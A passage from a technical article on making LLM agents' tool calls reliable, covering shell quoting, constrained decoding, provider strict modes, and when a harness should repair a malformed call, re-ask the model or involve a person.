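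The researchers varied whether the harness ran the command directly or put it inside another Bash command without escaping its quotes. Commands for remote machines often pass through a second shell in this way. Suppose the model writes `git commit -m "Fix the parser"`. With the extra shell, the full command is:

```
bash -c "git commit -m "Fix the parser""
```

The outer shell ends its quoted text just before `Fix`, so the inner shell receives only `git commit -m Fix`. Git records the message `Fix` and reports success.

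The researchers also varied whether the prompt told the model about the extra shell. They stored every reply and ran it both ways, so that a difference between the two runs could only come from the path. These are the results for GPT-5.6-sol:

| | Run directly | Run through the extra shell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model not told about the extra shell | 94.6% | 30.4% |
| Model told about it | 55.4% | 91.1% |

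The extra shell lowered the score by 64.3 points, and the model regained 60.7 of them by writing its commands differently. A benchmark that compared only 94.6% with 91.1% would miss most of that effect. The rewritten commands did badly when the harness ran them directly, so giving the model an outdated description of the path can do as much damage as giving it none.

When the harness ran the same replies with and without the extra shell, the shell lowered success by 55.4 to 73.2 points across eight model configurations. Telling the model about the shell recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points for six of them, made no difference for Qwen3.5-27B, and slightly lowered the score of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

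These differences can change which model looks better. Gemini-3.5-Flash beat GPT-5.6-sol by one task when the harness ran commands directly, but lost by 18 when the harness used the extra shell and both models were told about it. Li and colleagues found four other reversals among 26 comparable pairs of configurations, but each depended on a difference of a single task. Yang and colleagues found a similar reversal with two older models. Qwen2.5-72B answered 29 more of 135 questions than Hermes-3 when tools received their arguments as JSON, but slightly fewer through PowerShell.

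More reasoning didn't help the models when they hadn't been told about the extra shell. Success on those replies stayed between 23% and 34% when the researchers raised the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. When told about the shell, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 each passed all 56 tasks at a high effort setting. Newer models may well adapt to an extra shell more reliably, but only if they know about it.

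The two studies seem to disagree about whether an agent can repair the path from inside. Yang and colleagues conclude that it can't. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B passed fewer tasks after they described the path to it. QuoteBench suggests that this conclusion applies to weaker models and that strong ones can often adapt. Even so, repairing the harness is the better fix when the developer controls it. In QuoteBench, escaping the command correctly or putting it in a temporary file removed the effect for all 448 stored replies.

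QuoteBench doesn't show how often agents encounter an extra shell in practice, because it adds an unescaped one on purpose. It also tests only Bash, with one attempt per task and no chance to recover. A temporary file wouldn't be enough on Windows, where Yang and colleagues found that it reveals every failure caused by Claude Code's wrapper but none of the 48 that arose when PowerShell passed arguments to a program.

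### Tools that avoid the shell

A harness can avoid many of these problems by giving the model separate tools for common jobs, such as writing a file or making a commit. The harness then receives the text as a JSON value, and no shell parses it.

This works only if the software builds the JSON correctly. When Li and colleagues pasted the stored commands into JSON strings without escaping them, success fell by 51.8 to 66.1 points, about as much as with the extra shell. Using a standard JSON library caused no loss.

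The tool itself can also change a value. Yang and colleagues tested MCP servers that accept structured arguments. One server, for web pages, changed a backslash in an address to a forward slash. Another, for files, received the file name `a:b` on Windows, where a colon has a special meaning. It stored the text in a hidden part of a file named `a` instead and reported success.

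## Does constrained decoding remove the need for repair?

Repair layers, type conversion and fixes for shell commands all act after the model has written its call. Constrained decoding acts earlier, by preventing the model from writing text that breaks the schema. This makes most repairs of syntax, types and field names unnecessary. But it can't make the model choose the right values, and it can prevent the invalid output that would have been the only sign that the model had no good value.

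### How a grammar blocks tokens

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding adds a program that turns the schema into a grammar and tracks where the text is in that grammar. At each step, the program finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid call. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

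If *p*(*t*) is the model's own probability for token *t*, the new probability is

*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *α* if the grammar allows *t*, and 0 if it doesn't,

where *α* is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call *α* the feasible mass. If it is close to 1, the model was about to write something valid anyway, and the constraint changes almost nothing. If it is close to 0, the constraint overrides a strong preference.

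In a call to `delete_records`, the grammar allows a digit after `"older_than_days": ` but not a quote, so the model can't write the number as text. Only `_run` can follow `"dry`, so the misspelled `dryrun` that turned a count into a deletion would come out as `dry_run`.

### How a constraint can hide the model's intent

Suppose a tool for sorting support tickets has a required field, `urgency`, with two allowed values, "low" and "high". A customer sends an unreadable attachment and no text. Without a constraint, the model would usually write "unknown":

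| Value | Model's own probability | After the constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "unknown" | 90% | 0% |
| "low" | 7% | 7 / 10 = 70% |
| "high" | 3% | 3 / 10 = 30% |

The feasible mass is only 0.1, but the output doesn't show this. The tool receives "low" 70% of the time, or every time if the software always picks the most likely token. A model that had read the ticket and classified it as minor would produce the same text.

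Keeping the raw output doesn't help, because "low" is what the model wrote. The constraint acted before the call was emitted, so the emitted and executed calls match, and this isn't a silent change as defined earlier. Without the constraint, "unknown" would have reached a validator, and the developer would have learned from the error that the schema lacked an option.

A constraint can hide a missing field in the same way. Suppose the model again tries to limit a deletion with `"status": "expired"`, a field that `delete_records` doesn't have. A grammar that forbids extra fields blocks the name, so the model will probably close the call without it. The tool then deletes all 412 old sessions, just as it would if a parser had dropped the field. But now the call contains no trace of the restriction, although if the model reasoned before the call, that reasoning may still mention it.

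Someone who runs their own model can record the feasible mass at each step and look for low values. Reddy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the total log of the feasible mass and whether the structured answer was correct. That correlation is strong enough to make low values useful as a warning, though a low value may only mean that the model was about to write a sentence instead of an opening bracket. A low value at a field such as `urgency` is more informative.

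Constrained decoding also distorts output because the grammar allows any token that can lead to a valid call, however unlikely the model is to write that call. Suppose a field allows only "delete" and "archive", and the model on its own would write "delete_after_review" 59% of the time, "delete" 1% and "archive" 40%. The first token is therefore "delete" 60% of the time. The grammar allows that token, then blocks "_after_review" and leaves only the closing quote. As a result, the tool deletes 60% of the time, although the model would have written plain "delete" only 1% of the time.

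If the software instead chose between complete valid answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, it would choose "delete" in 1/41 of cases, or about 2.4%. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes a family of methods with this aim, called grammar-aligned decoding. Exact sampling takes too much computation, so these methods approximate it.

### What the providers' strict modes cover

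In *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI promises that responses from GPT-4o and later models will follow the developer's schema. For JSON mode, an older setting, it promises only valid JSON. OpenAI tells developers that they don't need to validate the format of Structured Outputs responses, except when a response hits its token limit or the model refuses for safety reasons. Refusals arrive as a separate value that a program can detect, according to *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*.

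Anthropic launched its version of constrained decoding as a beta in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). A developer turns it on for a tool with `strict: true`. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the method as "grammar-constrained sampling". Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists support for models up to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but on Amazon Bedrock the feature works only through an older integration, for Opus 4.6 and some earlier models. A developer who moves an agent to Bedrock's newer integration would lose the guarantee that tool calls match their schema.

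Google's Gemini API also accepts schemas, but its limits are less clear. *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes a warning in the documentation that the service "may reject very large or deeply nested schemas". The post describes this as too vague to design a schema around, and reports that models from OpenAI and Grok accepted the same schema.

dottxt, a company that sells a competing service, compares the providers' limits in its documentation:

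| Limit | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels of nesting | 10 | None documented | None documented |
| Fields in total | 5,000 | None documented | None documented |
| Values in lists of allowed values | 1,000 | None documented | None documented |

A provider marked "None documented" may still have a limit, as the Google developer discovered. According to dottxt, Anthropic also allows at most 24 optional parameters per request and doesn't support schemas that refer to themselves, which OpenAI allows. `delete_records` has two optional parameters, so an agent with thirteen similar tools would exceed Anthropic's limit, and Pi would then resend the request without strict mode.

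OpenAI handles optional fields differently. According to Schema Gateway's *OpenAI structured output guide*, a vendor's page, fields that look optional often have to become required fields that accept `null`. The model must then write a value for `dry_run`, so no unseen default applies. But if the tool's code tests `if dry_run:`, `null` counts as false and the tool deletes the rows. A developer should therefore require true or false for `dry_run` and allow `null` only for fields such as `limit`, where its meaning is obvious and harmless.

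Strict modes also don't enforce some of the rules a schema can contain. *claude-agent 0.2.25*, a third-party library for building agents with Claude, lists the rules that Anthropic's feature didn't support in November 2025, including minimum and maximum values for numbers, string lengths, and most limits on array size. Anthropic has since added support for more complex schemas, so the list may be out of date. While it was accurate, a minimum of 1 for `older_than_days` would not have stopped Claude from generating 0.

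When a developer's schema contains rules the provider doesn't support, Anthropic's Python library transforms the schema before sending it, then validates the response. Its Java library rejects the schema instead. A developer who writes the request by hand gets neither check and has to run a validator to enforce the rules the provider leaves out.

### Five small models on 14 tasks

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, September 2026) measured the structure and the content of model output separately. The study tested five open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, including generating JSON, calling functions and extracting data from receipts and business cards. Each model did every task without a constraint and with two programs that enforce a schema, Outlines and XGrammar.

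Without a constraint, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs fit the schema. With either program, all of them did. Content improved too:

| Model | Content score, no constraint | With Outlines | With XGrammar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
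| Qwen3-4B | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Constrained decoding helped most clearly on a receipt. Two models had written prices as text, such as `"4.98"` or `"$4.98"`, where the schema required numbers. The constraint made them write the correct numbers, so there was no need to convert text or handle dollar signs afterward.

Another task required two calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with and without a constraint. The schema required at least one call, so one call was valid. A schema that required two would have forced the model to write a second call, but the content of that call might have been useless. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the scoring checked only that the required parameters were present.

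An empty email is easy to spot if a person reads it, but an agent that sends it automatically gets a report of success. Requiring a longer body in the schema would probably just produce a longer list of numbers.

Outlines and XGrammar both produced valid output every time, but Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.929 with one and 0.986 with the other. The models always picked the likeliest token, so two perfect implementations of the same grammar should have given the same text. The two tools may allow different spacing, which can change what a small model generates next. XGrammar also prepared schemas faster, taking 4 to 8 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 5 seconds on average for Outlines.

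Each model did each of the 14 tasks once per condition, so a single failure lowers a model's validity score by 7.1 points. The models are also far weaker than those in most commercial agents. Larger models would probably make the second call more often, but not because of the constraint.

Albayaydh and colleagues cite a comparison on a benchmark category that needs several calls. Models in dedicated function-calling modes made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 for models that responded to ordinary prompts. These modes don't always constrain decoding, so this is weak evidence about constraints, but it suggests that an interface built for cleaner calls can increase other kinds of error.

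### Does a required format make answers worse?

Researchers have disagreed for two years about whether requiring a format makes models reason less well. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the dispute by testing models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. The models scored lower on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a structured format, and stricter formats generally lowered scores more. But on classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as plain text or better, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

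Part of the damage came from the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the `answer` field before the `reason` field, so it answered before doing any reasoning. Putting `reason` first might have avoided this. Tam and colleagues also tried OpenAI's newer schema-enforcing mode with GPT-4o mini. It scored 86.1% on the same task, compared with 83.1% in plain language, but 91.7% on school math problems, compared with 94.6% in plain language.

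In March 2026, Reddy and colleagues blamed the constraint itself. Their argument uses the feasible mass *α*, the probability the model gives to the tokens the grammar allows. A model asked a math question would naturally begin with a word, but the grammar forces it to begin with a bracket. Each forced token shifts the model's distribution by log(1/*α*), measured as KL divergence. These shifts add up over the text, so the model ends up continuing a text it would rarely have started without the constraint.

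One of their examples is the equation 3(2*x* − 1) = 81. The constrained model answered 27, the intermediate value of 2*x* − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

One remedy is draft-conditioned decoding, in which the model first writes a free draft, then writes the structured answer under the constraint with the draft in its context. The draft makes valid tokens more likely, so the constraint has less to override. On school math problems, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to 39.0%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 49.4% to 73.9%.

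However, the second step doesn't always preserve the draft's answer. In four models that Reddy and colleagues examined, between 73% and 84% of correct drafts led to a correct final answer. In the rest, the model wrote a wrong answer in valid JSON after a correct draft. An agent that did this would draft a sound plan and then take a different action, so a harness that uses drafts should keep them for comparison.

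### A proof that constraints do no harm

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It proved that a constraint can't lower the probability of the right answer if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same, and the schema allows the right answer.

The proof is short. Let *P* be the model's own probability of writing the right answer, and let *Z*₁ to *Z*ₜ be the feasible mass at each of its tokens. The constraint never blocks a token of the right answer, so it only divides each token's probability by the feasible mass at that step. The new probability is

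*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ).

Each *Z* is at most 1, so the result is at least *P*. It is larger than *P* if the constraint blocks anything the model might have written along the way.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open models. When Llama3-8B reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON, it scored 53.6% on the last-letter task. Enforcing the JSON format did not change the score, but requiring exactly four letters, one per word, raised it to 71.0%. In one case, a model's reasoning had correctly found o, y, a and a, but it answered "oya" without the four-letter requirement and "oyaa" with it.

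That correction worked because the reasoning contained the missing letter. If a schema requires an eight-digit customer number and the user has typed only seven digits, the same kind of constraint would make the model supply an eighth digit, and the call would look up a different customer.

The third condition of the proof matters in practice. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", but let them output only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points across the four models. A tool whose description uses different words from its schema creates a milder version of this conflict.

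The proof also guarantees less than an agent needs. In the `urgency` example, suppose the right answer is "high". The constraint raises its probability from 3% to 30%, as the proof guarantees, but it also raises the probability of "low" from 7% to 70%. A benchmark gives no marks for either "unknown" or "low", so the constraint only improves the score. In an agent, "unknown" would have caused an error, while "low" sends the ticket to the bottom of the queue.

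### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study scores a right answer in the wrong format. Reddy and colleagues report results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in both ways. The middle column below comes from a separate experiment whose prompt may have differed slightly:

| Model size | Right answer in any format, no constraint | Right answer in valid format, no constraint | With the constraint |
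| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 7B | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 14B | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

The constrained scores are much lower than those in the first column, but they are no lower than those in the second, which is what the proof predicts. Results on other tasks are more mixed. On school math problems, the constraint lowered the 14B model's score from 91.1% to 86.4%, even with format errors counted as wrong.

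The table also shows that the constraint didn't recover the answers that were right but badly formatted. A program extracting them from the unconstrained text would have done much better than the constraint. Nguyen and colleagues count JSON inside a code fence as a failure, and under that rule Gemma2-9B scored 0% on school math problems without a constraint and 86.7% with one. Removing a code fence is a lossless repair, so a harness with a modest repair layer would probably have achieved some of that gain without a constraint.

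Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the constraint. In six open models, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Reddy and colleagues found the reverse in a similar comparison, where the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points and the constraint usually lowered them by far more. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues found that automatic matching on MATH-500 missed correct answers written in different markup, which exaggerated the loss, so they had a model judge whether answers were equivalent.

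The effect of requiring a format also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or no performance when Lee and colleagues asked them for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise found that the same format can be harmless for strong models and very harmful for weak ones. It also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

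But a strong model can fail badly when a provider enforces an unfamiliar format. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on MATH-500 when the software enforced an XML grammar. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON did not cause this problem, probably because OpenAI had trained the model for JSON.

Letting the model reason first seems to solve most of the problem. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy either by letting the model think before its structured answer or by having it answer freely and reformat afterwards. Many current agents already reason before calling a tool. If a strong model does so and its JSON schema allows the right call, reduced quality is a weak reason to leave strict mode off.

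However, none of these studies tested that situation directly. They mostly used math and logic questions, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where a constraint can rule out incorrect calls as well as bad formatting. Testing current frontier models on long agent sessions would be more useful than running more tests on math problems.

### Errors that remain

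Even a perfect constraint leaves several ways for a call to go wrong.

- **Cut-off output.** The constraint controls which token comes next, but it can't guarantee that the model reaches the final bracket before its limit.
- **Invented values.** If `older_than_days` is required and the user only said "old sessions", the model has to write some number once it has started the call. It can ask the user instead, but only if it decides to before the call begins.
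- **Wrong but valid values.** An integer field accepts 9 as readily as 90.
- **Changes after generation.** A harness can still fill in a default, and PowerShell can still remove the quotes from a commit message.

Providers' examples can make the guarantee sound broader than it is. The November 2025 version of Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers. Without strict mode, Claude might write "two" or "2" as text. With it, according to the page, "you're guaranteed `passengers: 2`". The schema guarantees only an integer, so a 3 would also pass, though Claude will very probably write 2.

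*ATLAS-RTC* (Cruz, 2026) describes a controller that nudges the model toward a valid structure, blocks tokens only when the risk of an error rises, and can back up a few tokens to try again. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised first-attempt success on tool calls from 28.3% to 58.3%. It has the same limitation as stricter methods, because it mostly leaves the values unchanged, and Cruz doesn't claim that it makes them correct.

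### Refusing or steering

Strict validation enforces the same schema after the model has finished. The two methods treat the same mistakes very differently:

| What the model would write on its own | Strict validation | Constrained decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `"dry_run": True` | Error | The model writes `true` |
| `"older_than_days": "90"` | Error | The model writes a number, probably 90 |
| `"dryrun": true` | Error that can name the field | The model probably writes `dry_run` |
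| `"status": "expired"` | Error that can name the field | The restriction disappears |
| No `older_than_days` | Error that can name the field | The model writes some number |
| `"older_than_days": 9` instead of 90 | Passes | Passes |

Constrained decoding is better for the first three mistakes, because the intended call is obvious and it saves a retry. Validation is better for the next two, where the error shows that the tool or the request is missing something.

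Validation helps more through the error message than through the refusal. If a harness rejected "unknown" and reran the same prompt until the model wrote an allowed value, it would need ten attempts on average and still get "low" 70% of the time. Returning the error gives the model a chance to ask for a readable attachment. The model might still pick "low", but the log would then include its original "unknown".

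A developer can use both, constraining decoding to prevent format errors and running a validator to apply the rules that the provider's strict mode skips. The schema also needs a value for a missing answer. Adding "unknown" to the allowed values of `urgency` raises the feasible mass from 0.1 to 1, and the model again writes "unknown" 90% of the time. For `older_than_days`, the schema could accept `null`, and the harness would then ask the user for an age instead of passing the `null` to the tool.

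## When should a repaired call be allowed to run?

Even with strict modes and validators, a harness will receive some calls that it can't run as written. Suppose an agent calls `delete_records` with `"older_than_days": "3 months"`. The harness could convert the text to a number and run the tool. The number should be about 90, but a converter that keeps only the leading digits would produce 3, and the tool would delete far more records than the user wanted. The harness could also reject the call and end the task, return an error so that the model rewrites the call, or show the user the proposed deletion and ask whether to run it.

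Ending the task protects the data but leaves the user without a result. A harness that refuses a call usually asks the model again, so the choice is mostly between repairing the call, asking again and involving a person.

### How well re-asking works

To re-ask, the harness adds the failed call and an error message to the conversation, usually as a tool result flagged as an error, and the model writes its next call. A call that failed validation never reached the tool, so trying again can't repeat an action. Retrying after an error from the tool itself can, because the tool may have finished its work just before the connection timed out. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents that retried after such errors without checking the outcome often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Checking first prevented many of these duplicates.

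Recent models seldom need a second attempt to fit a schema. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), models assessed 250 security findings and answered in a fixed format. GLM-5.2 needed a second attempt at seven answers, Claude Sonnet 5 at one and GPT-5.6 at none. Two more of Sonnet 5's answers remained unusable.

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models without constrained decoding, allowing up to three retries at each of three steps. Of 973 runs, 948 finished. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the effect of re-asking most clearly, because all 475 of its first attempts were wrapped in a code fence and failed. Retries produced a passing answer in 451 of those cases, but the model needed 9.4 attempts per completed run instead of three. Passing meant only that the answer fit the schema, as Verma did not check whether it was correct.

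In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) replayed benchmark tasks up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and tested whether the model still left every service in the right state. On average, five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, recovered in 79 to 83% of trials when a value was in the wrong unit or format, such as "40 gallons" where the tool takes a number, and in 86 to 88% when a required field was missing. The researchers planted these mistakes, so models may find it harder to correct their own.

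### What the error message should contain

Those narrow ranges cover six different error messages. The message "Operation failed." worked about as well as one that named the fault, presumably because the model could identify the fault from its own call.

The wording of the error message mattered far more when the fault was outside the call. After a login expired, the models recovered 82% of the time if the message only stated the cause. If it also included an instruction to run a terminal command, which they couldn't do, recovery fell to 45%, and for GPT-6 Astra it fell from 75% to 6%. When a service had reached its rate limit, the models recovered 6% of the time after the message "Wait before retrying." and 88% of the time after a message that named the call to repeat. An error message should therefore suggest only steps that the agent can take with its own tools.

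Detailed feedback also helps when a fault is hard to see. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), models wrote mathematical certificates for a program to verify. A generic request to retry fixed 1 of 26 failures, the verifier's raw diagnostics fixed 17, and structured feedback fixed 21. But the advice doesn't always have to match the fault. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), which studied agents that act by writing code, guided retries recovered 85.3% of 252 failures within five attempts, compared with 68.3% for fresh attempts without guidance. Advice meant for a different kind of failure recovered 86.1%.

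An accurate error message can still omit the fault that matters. In Verma's study, the parser stopped at the code fence and reported only that the JSON was invalid, though many of the answers inside were also too long. About 32% of the retry messages omitted a second fault like this. All 24 Haiku answers that never passed still exceeded a length limit at the end. A harness could remove the fence, which is a lossless repair, and then report any remaining faults. Verma recommends this but did not test it.

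The position of the error message can also affect whether a model retries. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In their first experiment, five of six models repeated a call after a temporary error at most 37% of the time when the error stayed in the tool result, but almost always when the harness moved it into a note in the user's turn. With the error moved, one Llama model kept calling the tool even after errors that no retry could fix. This problem went away when the harness left the failed call in place and added the note after it as a new user message.

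### Loops and valid wrong values

A model that is asked again may repeat the failed call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the conversation included the failed call and its error, the probability of writing that call, out of four possible calls, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. This was mostly because the models tended to copy the call's text. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of the effect, but an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt was worst, because it restored the conversation that had produced the mistake. The Cursor agent that rewound its session and hit the same error at the same byte may have had this problem.

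Larger models also repeat calls. According to *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash repeated at least one call exactly in 30 to 45% of tasks on two benchmarks when it planned one step at a time.

Limiting retries contains the damage, but some developers set no limit. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops with no effective limit, 17 of them retry loops. One project keeps calling the model until its output parses, and discards the parser's errors. If each attempt independently had an 80% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 99.2% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so a harness should also stop early when the new call is identical to the failed one.

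A worse outcome is a retry that passes validation with a wrong value. Pan's *The Hallucinated Tool Argument That Passed Schema Validation* describes an agent that looks up order ORD-739241, gets a "not found" error, and tries 739242 and then 739243. Each number fits the schema, and the log looks like a careful search. If the tool cancelled orders instead, the third guess might cancel a stranger's order. Pan suggests checking that the order exists before the tool runs, and telling the model to ask the user if it doesn't.

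A schema can push a model toward a wrong value. In one of Verma's runs, a model wrote the identifier `888_7th_avenue` for a street address, but the schema required identifiers to start with a letter. The identifier matched the address, but a retry makes the model invent another, such as `building_888_7th_avenue`, which may not match the name in a database.

Retries can also spoil parts that were right. In *Logical AI OS* (2026), models rewrote whole answers until a checker accepted them, and the number of usable answers fell from 57 to 36 out of 60. Patching only the faulty part left 45 usable. These were text answers, but a harness can check for the same problem in tool calls by comparing each retry with the original. If the error concerned only `older_than_days` and the new call also names a different table, a person should review it.

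Another model can sometimes catch a wrong value that fits the schema. In *ToolCritic*, Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find tool-use errors and explain them to the main model, which then revised its response once. This raised accuracy by up to 13%. Asking the main model to find its own errors without outside feedback did not work and sometimes made results worse.

### A rule for choosing between repair and re-asking

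Suppose a repair produces the wrong call with probability *p*, a wrong call does damage *D*, and re-asking costs *c*. Repairing is cheaper when

*pD* < *c*.

With invented numbers, if one repair in 200 is wrong (*p* = 0.5%) and a retry costs 2 cents, the threshold is $0.02 / 0.005 = $4 of damage from a wrong call. A search that returns the wrong records usually does less damage than that, so the harness may repair a search call and run it. A wrong deletion can easily do more, so the harness should ask the model again.

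The probability that a repair changes a call's meaning depends on the repair. Removing a code fence almost never does, so the rule permits it even when the call deletes something. Turning "3 months" into a number is much less certain to preserve the intended value.

The simple rule assumes that re-asking always gives the right call. Suppose instead that 0.1% of re-asked calls still run with a wrong value, and that asking a person costs $1 of their time and always gives the right answer. The expected costs are then:

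| Call | Damage if wrong | Repair | Re-ask | Ask a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | $0.10 | $0.0005 | $0.02 | $1.00 |
| Deletion with a backup | $200 | $1.00 | $0.22 | $1.00 |
| Deletion without a backup | $20,000 | $100.00 | $20.02 | $1.00 |

Repairing the call is cheapest when a mistake would do less than $5 of damage, and asking a person to approve it is cheapest when the damage would exceed $980. The figures in the last column are optimistic, since people often approve things without reading them.

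The hardest number to estimate is *p*. If 300 test repairs contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. For the $20,000 deletion, the simple rule permits a repair only if fewer than one in a million goes wrong, and showing that would take about three million error-free tests. Running that many is impractical, so it is simpler to forbid uncertain repairs for tools that can cause losses this large.

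Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible harm. A company can absorb many small losses, but a single leak of medical records may put it out of business and harm patients who never agreed to the risk. The developer saves the 2 cents, but the user is harmed if the repair is wrong. Errors in repair code also come in groups, because a faulty rule makes the same mistake in every matching call until someone notices.

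An agent is unlikely to notice in time that a repair has changed its call. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London, after the model had written the call. The altered call ran without an error in 277 tasks that the agents had answered correctly without the change, and they got 186 of these wrong. The models were older, such as GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3, so current models may notice more often, but anyone estimating *D* shouldn't assume that they will.

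### Where existing systems draw the line

Codebuff, a coding agent, decides whether to repair a malformed call based on the tool's risk. It repairs bare strings in calls to discovery tools, which only look for things, but rejects malformed calls that write files or launch other agents.

Docker's agent decides whether to run a repaired call based on the kind of mistake. *feat(tools): generic input-shape repair for tool calls (validate-then-repair)* (trungutt, 2026) describes four narrow repairs, which run only after a strict parse has failed. One wraps a bare string in a list, and another unpacks a list that the model wrote as text. If the repaired call still doesn't parse, the model receives the original error. Parsing strictly first protects a call that writes the text `[1,2,3]` to a file, because that field expects text, so the call passes the strict parse and the repair code never touches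 it.

These repairs apply to the tool that removes directories as well as to the one that reads files. For a bare path, this is reasonable, because `"build"` and `["build"]` almost certainly mean the same thing. The fourth repair is riskier because it drops a `null` from a field that needs a single value, and Go then supplies zero. In `delete_records`, a `null` age would delete every session, as with Zod.

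Dyad, an open-source app builder, checks the path its deletion tool is about to use, whether the model, a repair or a default produced it. Since a March 2026 change by wwwillchen, the tool has refused blank paths and any path that resolves to the project's root folder. According to an automated review of the change, a call to delete `foo/..`, which leads back to the root, could previously have wiped the whole project. The same change pauses the agent after 50 tool calls until the user tells it to continue.

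Iyer proposes the strictest design, a closed registry. The harness looks up every call in a complete list of tools and their arguments, and rejects any call that doesn't match exactly, even if the tool name is only misspelled. Iyer also tested a lenient version that accepted names one character away from a real one, and it let through about a third of the calls to invented tools. The strict version still passed 61 of 400 test calls that carried another tool's arguments, because those arguments happened to fit.

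### Making repairs visible

A repair is less dangerous if the people and programs around it can see it. Besides the raw text and the executed arguments, the harness can log the rule behind every difference between them:

```json
{
  "model": "example-model",
  "tool": "delete_records",
  "emitted": "{\"table\": \"sessions\", \"older_than_days\": \"90\", \"dry_run\": true}",
  "executed": {"table": "sessions", "older_than_days": 90,
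               "dry_run": true, "limit": null},
  "changes": [
    {"field": "older_than_days", "rule": "text to integer"},
    {"field": "limit", "rule": "default"}
  ]
}
```

An approval prompt can highlight the same fields, so a person knows which values the model didn't write. If the harness also sends the model the list of changes and the executed arguments, the model sees the correction that a silent repair would have hidden, and no retry is needed. Gurram's logs kept both the emitted and the executed arguments, but the agents saw only the results. No one seems to have tested how many wrong values an agent would notice if it saw both.

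Software that rewrites the conversation needs the same treatment. The program by Woo and colleagues, which moves error messages, records every failure it detects, the rule it applied, and whether it changed the conversation. It puts this information in a log and in a header of its response.

Docker's agent logs each successful repair with the tool's name, so developers can compare repair rates between models and tools. A sudden rise after an update points to a new fault, perhaps in a schema or a server. If one tool needs far more repairs than the others, its description may be confusing. Developers can also estimate *p* by comparing a sample of repaired calls with their raw text.

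A developer can also estimate the error rate of repairs by deliberately damaging valid calls from the logs, for example by removing a bracket or cutting off the end. The damaged calls go through the harness, which records the resulting calls instead of running them. Because the original calls are known, no one has to judge what the model meant. Suppose the harness restores 995 calls, returns errors for 200, and produces a different call for 5. It has then repaired 1,000 calls and got 5 wrong, an error rate of 0.5%.

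The damage should resemble the mistakes models make, in similar proportions, or the estimate will be misleading. The tests should also include valid calls that look broken, such as the one with the file containing `[1,2,3]`. Docker's tests cover one such case, where applying two repairs in the wrong order would turn a list of two paths into a single strange path. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) provides repeatable failures for testing whether an agent recovers.

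### The cost of being strict

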